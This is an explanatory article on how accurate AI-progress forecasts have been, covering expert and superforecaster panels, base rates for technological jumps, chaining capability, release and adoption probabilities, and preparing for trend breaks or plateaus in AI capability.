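These results only partly support the idea that social forecasts are less accurate than technical ones. The scenario was wrong about Chinese policy and the race between American companies, but its revenue forecast was closer than its forecast for SWE-bench. Other revenue forecasts did worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey in which forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end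 of the year, and the best model reached 81%. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, found in the spring that revenue was well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year.

Kokotajlo's own timelines grew longer during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A shift of more than a year in a single quarter shows how uncertain forecasts are, even when they come from a detailed model.

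### Experts and superforecasters

Panels can average out the mistakes of individuals, but not mistakes that most members share. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 people. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

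The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, on the exam questions of MMLU, and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached a probability of about 9% on MATH, 7% on MMLU and 20% on QuALITY, while specialists had given them about 21%, 25% and 44%. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about a fast-moving field.

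A newer panel made a similar mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members predicted the best time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

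The panel seems very likely to have relied on an outdated trend. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's original estimate from early 2025. The median expert also expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If that horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, it would have reached eight hours in about October 2026. However, METR estimated the 3.6-month rate for 50% success, and the 50% and 80% horizons do not always grow at the same rate.

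The same panel gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it comes by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can check these dates yet, but the panel's errors on benchmarks suggest they may be too late. However, skill on software tasks may be a poor guide to performance across all office jobs.

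Yearly forecasts of the AI industry have a mixed record. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, judging 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were, because a forecaster could score 100% by predicting only near-certain events, such as developers releasing new models.

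### How often do technologies jump?

Older technologies can provide a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described a search for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. The team measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly rose by 200, that would count as 100 years of progress.

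Ten events clearly passed the 100-year mark, including the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, and a ceramic that superconducted at a much higher temperature than any previous material. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The rate was about one jump per trend every thousand years.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, is also on the list. It cut the time to send a short message from days to minutes or hours, but failed after about three weeks. Lasting service began with a new cable in 1866, so even a jump of more than a century's progress took eight years to become a dependable product.

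These figures are hard to apply to AI. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a typical trend probably has fewer. Many of the trends are in physical quantities such as building height, and some older ones have few data points. Someone who follows many trends will also see jumps more often than the rate for a single trend suggests. With 50 independent trends, each with a 0.1% chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump in any given year is about 5%.

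The study's jumps are far larger than anything in the ECI. The jump that came with reasoning models equaled about eight months of progress. At 6 points a year, even a ten-year jump would be 60 points, more than the whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5. The base rate is a good reason to doubt forecasts of an overnight leap of that size, but not to ignore a lasting change of slope, which caused most of the error in the ECI forecast.

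### From a capability forecast to a product forecast

Suppose someone wants to know whether a tenth of American accountants will use an AI agent every week by the end of 2029 to prepare complete tax returns for small businesses. A capability trend answers only part of this. The agent must become reliable enough in time, a developer must release it for this purpose, and accountants must take it up. With invented but plausible numbers:

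P(wide use by 2029) = P(capability in time) × P(release, given capability) × P(wide use, given release)

= 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

Each stage is at least as likely as not to succeed, but the product probably won't be in wide use by the deadline. A forecaster who looked only at capability would be far too confident.

The multiplication is correct only if the forecaster estimates the second and third numbers assuming that the earlier stages have happened. People often estimate each stage as if the three were independent. The next table shows why that can mislead, using two equally likely futures, one in which cheap chips, clear liability rules and public trust help at every stage, and one in which their absence hurts at every stage.

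| | Favourable future | Unfavourable future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in time | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Release | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Wide use | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The averages are the same 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 as before, but the true chance of all three is 37%, not 28%. If the capability arrives in time, the favourable future becomes more likely, which raises the chances of release and use. A forecaster should therefore multiply 0.8 by about 0.74 for release and 0.63 for use.

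Dependence can also lower the result. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was so capable. If stronger capability makes release less likely, the figures in the release row might be swapped, with 0.5 in the first future and 0.9 in the second. The chance of all three then falls to 25%.

The timing of one stage also affects the chance of the next. If the capability arrives in early 2027, accountants have almost three years to adopt the product, but if it arrives in mid-2029 they have six months. In the cases compared earlier, the time from product to regular use ranged from four months to more than six years. A single figure of 0.5 for wide use therefore covers very different situations, and any news that changes the expected date of the capability should change this figure.

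The probability also depends on whether the forecast is about one particular developer or any developer. If three developers each have a 70% chance of releasing such an agent, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 97%. But a new law or a serious accident would affect all three, so the real figure is somewhere between 70% and 97%, and closer to 70% if government action is the main risk to a release.

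Some forecasters skip these steps and estimate use directly from capability. The AI Futures Project found that a leading developer's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At 14 points a year, revenue would grow about 8.6-fold annually. The group expected growth to slow, so it used five- to sevenfold instead. Anthropic's growth has since fallen slightly below that range, and OpenAI's has reportedly stalled. Revenue depends on prices, chips and competitors as well as capability, so the earlier relationship was not stable.

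### Which stage is the forecast about?

Many disagreements about AI timelines are partly about what the forecast covers. The AI Futures Project forecasts capability, and its dates now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. That definition depends on release and price as well as capability, so the two forecasts would give different dates even if everyone agreed about the technology.

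A useful forecast names the stage, the measure, the threshold and the deadline. "AI will transform accounting soon" names none of these. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is more precise. It names two tasks in each of five areas, including video, logistics and mathematics, and gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the other. Readers can later check whether AI did about four of the five easier tasks and only one of the five harder ones, though ten predictions are too few for a precise test.

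### Allowing for a trend break

A forecaster can allow for a break without knowing its date. The ECI has had one clear break in the 3.2 years from GPT-4 to Fable 5. If breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e^(−1/3.2), or about 27%. The true rate is hard to estimate from a single event, so this figure is only a starting point.

Epoch AI's trend reaches about 169 in early December 2026. This example starts from that value and assumes that any break comes immediately. The split between the three kinds of break is a guess.

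| Next 12 months | Weight | Growth in points | ECI in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend continues | 75% | 14 | 183 |
| Rate doubles | 10% | 28 | 197 |
| Rate falls to that of non-reasoning models | 10% | 6 | 175 |
| Plateau | 5% | 0 | 169 |

The weighted average is 183, the same as for the present trend. The mixture is still useful because it shows that a plan should also work at 175 and 197. A company that budgets only for the average will be badly prepared about a quarter of the time. A break halfway through the year would have a smaller effect by December but a larger one afterwards.

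#### Early signs

Forecasters should say in advance which results would change their minds. For example, Epoch AI's 90% range for the ECI score of a record-setting model on 31 December 2026 is 166 to 176. A record below 166 would suggest that progress had slowed, and a record above 176 would suggest that it had sped up again.

The first sign of a break is easy to miss. On Epoch AI's older trend, the upper limit in mid-September 2024 was 137.7, and o1-mini scored 136.6, so the first reasoning models looked like good results on the old trend. Only o1, which scored 142.7 in December, was clearly above the limit, which had risen to 139.2. An observer could have confirmed the break in March 2025 with the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Waiting for a second result is sensible because a single model has a 5% chance of exceeding the upper limit by luck, and among ten models there is a 40% chance that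 at least one will.

Other signs can appear before a record does. A new method whose results improve faster with compute than those of existing methods deserves attention even if it scores worse at first. A rising share of training budgets spent on reinforcement learning would make a slowdown more likely, though forecasters could track that share only if developers disclosed it. Further acceleration would be more likely if AI took over research work that people now do, though the evidence for that effect is still disputed.

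A government request for early access, or a new filter on a whole subject, suggests that a product will be delayed or restricted. The best signs of use are often administrative, such as an insurer's decision to pay for a procedure or a professional body's rule about who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. In accounting, a rise in the number of tax returns that AI agents prepare and clients pay for would be better evidence of use than a higher benchmark score.

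### Preparing for plateaus and jumps

Leicht (2024) argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a plateau can be dangerous because it looks reassuring. Lawmakers may lose interest in safety, and people who warned of rapid progress may lose credibility. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more organisations connect AI to their work. When progress resumes, developers can use much more compute at once, and a new model can reach millions of users through existing products. That leaves less time to find its faults before many people depend on it.

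The plateau Leicht worried about did not come. OpenAI released o1-preview 41 days after the article appeared, and progress sped up. But most of Leicht's advice applies equally well to a jump in progress. Leicht recommended that governments build up expertise, access to models and testing tools instead of writing narrow rules for one expected future. Advocates should also mention the possibility of a plateau when they make predictions, so that one quiet year does not discredit everything else they say. The objection is that this capacity costs money every year, and governments find it hard to keep paying for staff whose work seems unnecessary during a lull.

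How often an organisation should test AI models depends on how fast they improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an organisation that tests once a year will find a tenfold increase each time, and one that tests every three months will find an increase of about 80%. Testing costs little compared with a wrong decision about staff or equipment. A firm of accountants could run the same 50 old tax returns through the best available agent each quarter, record how many it gets right and how long a person needs to check them, and decide beforehand what result would justify a trial with real clients. The firm would lose a few days of work if progress stalled, but it would learn of any jump within three months.
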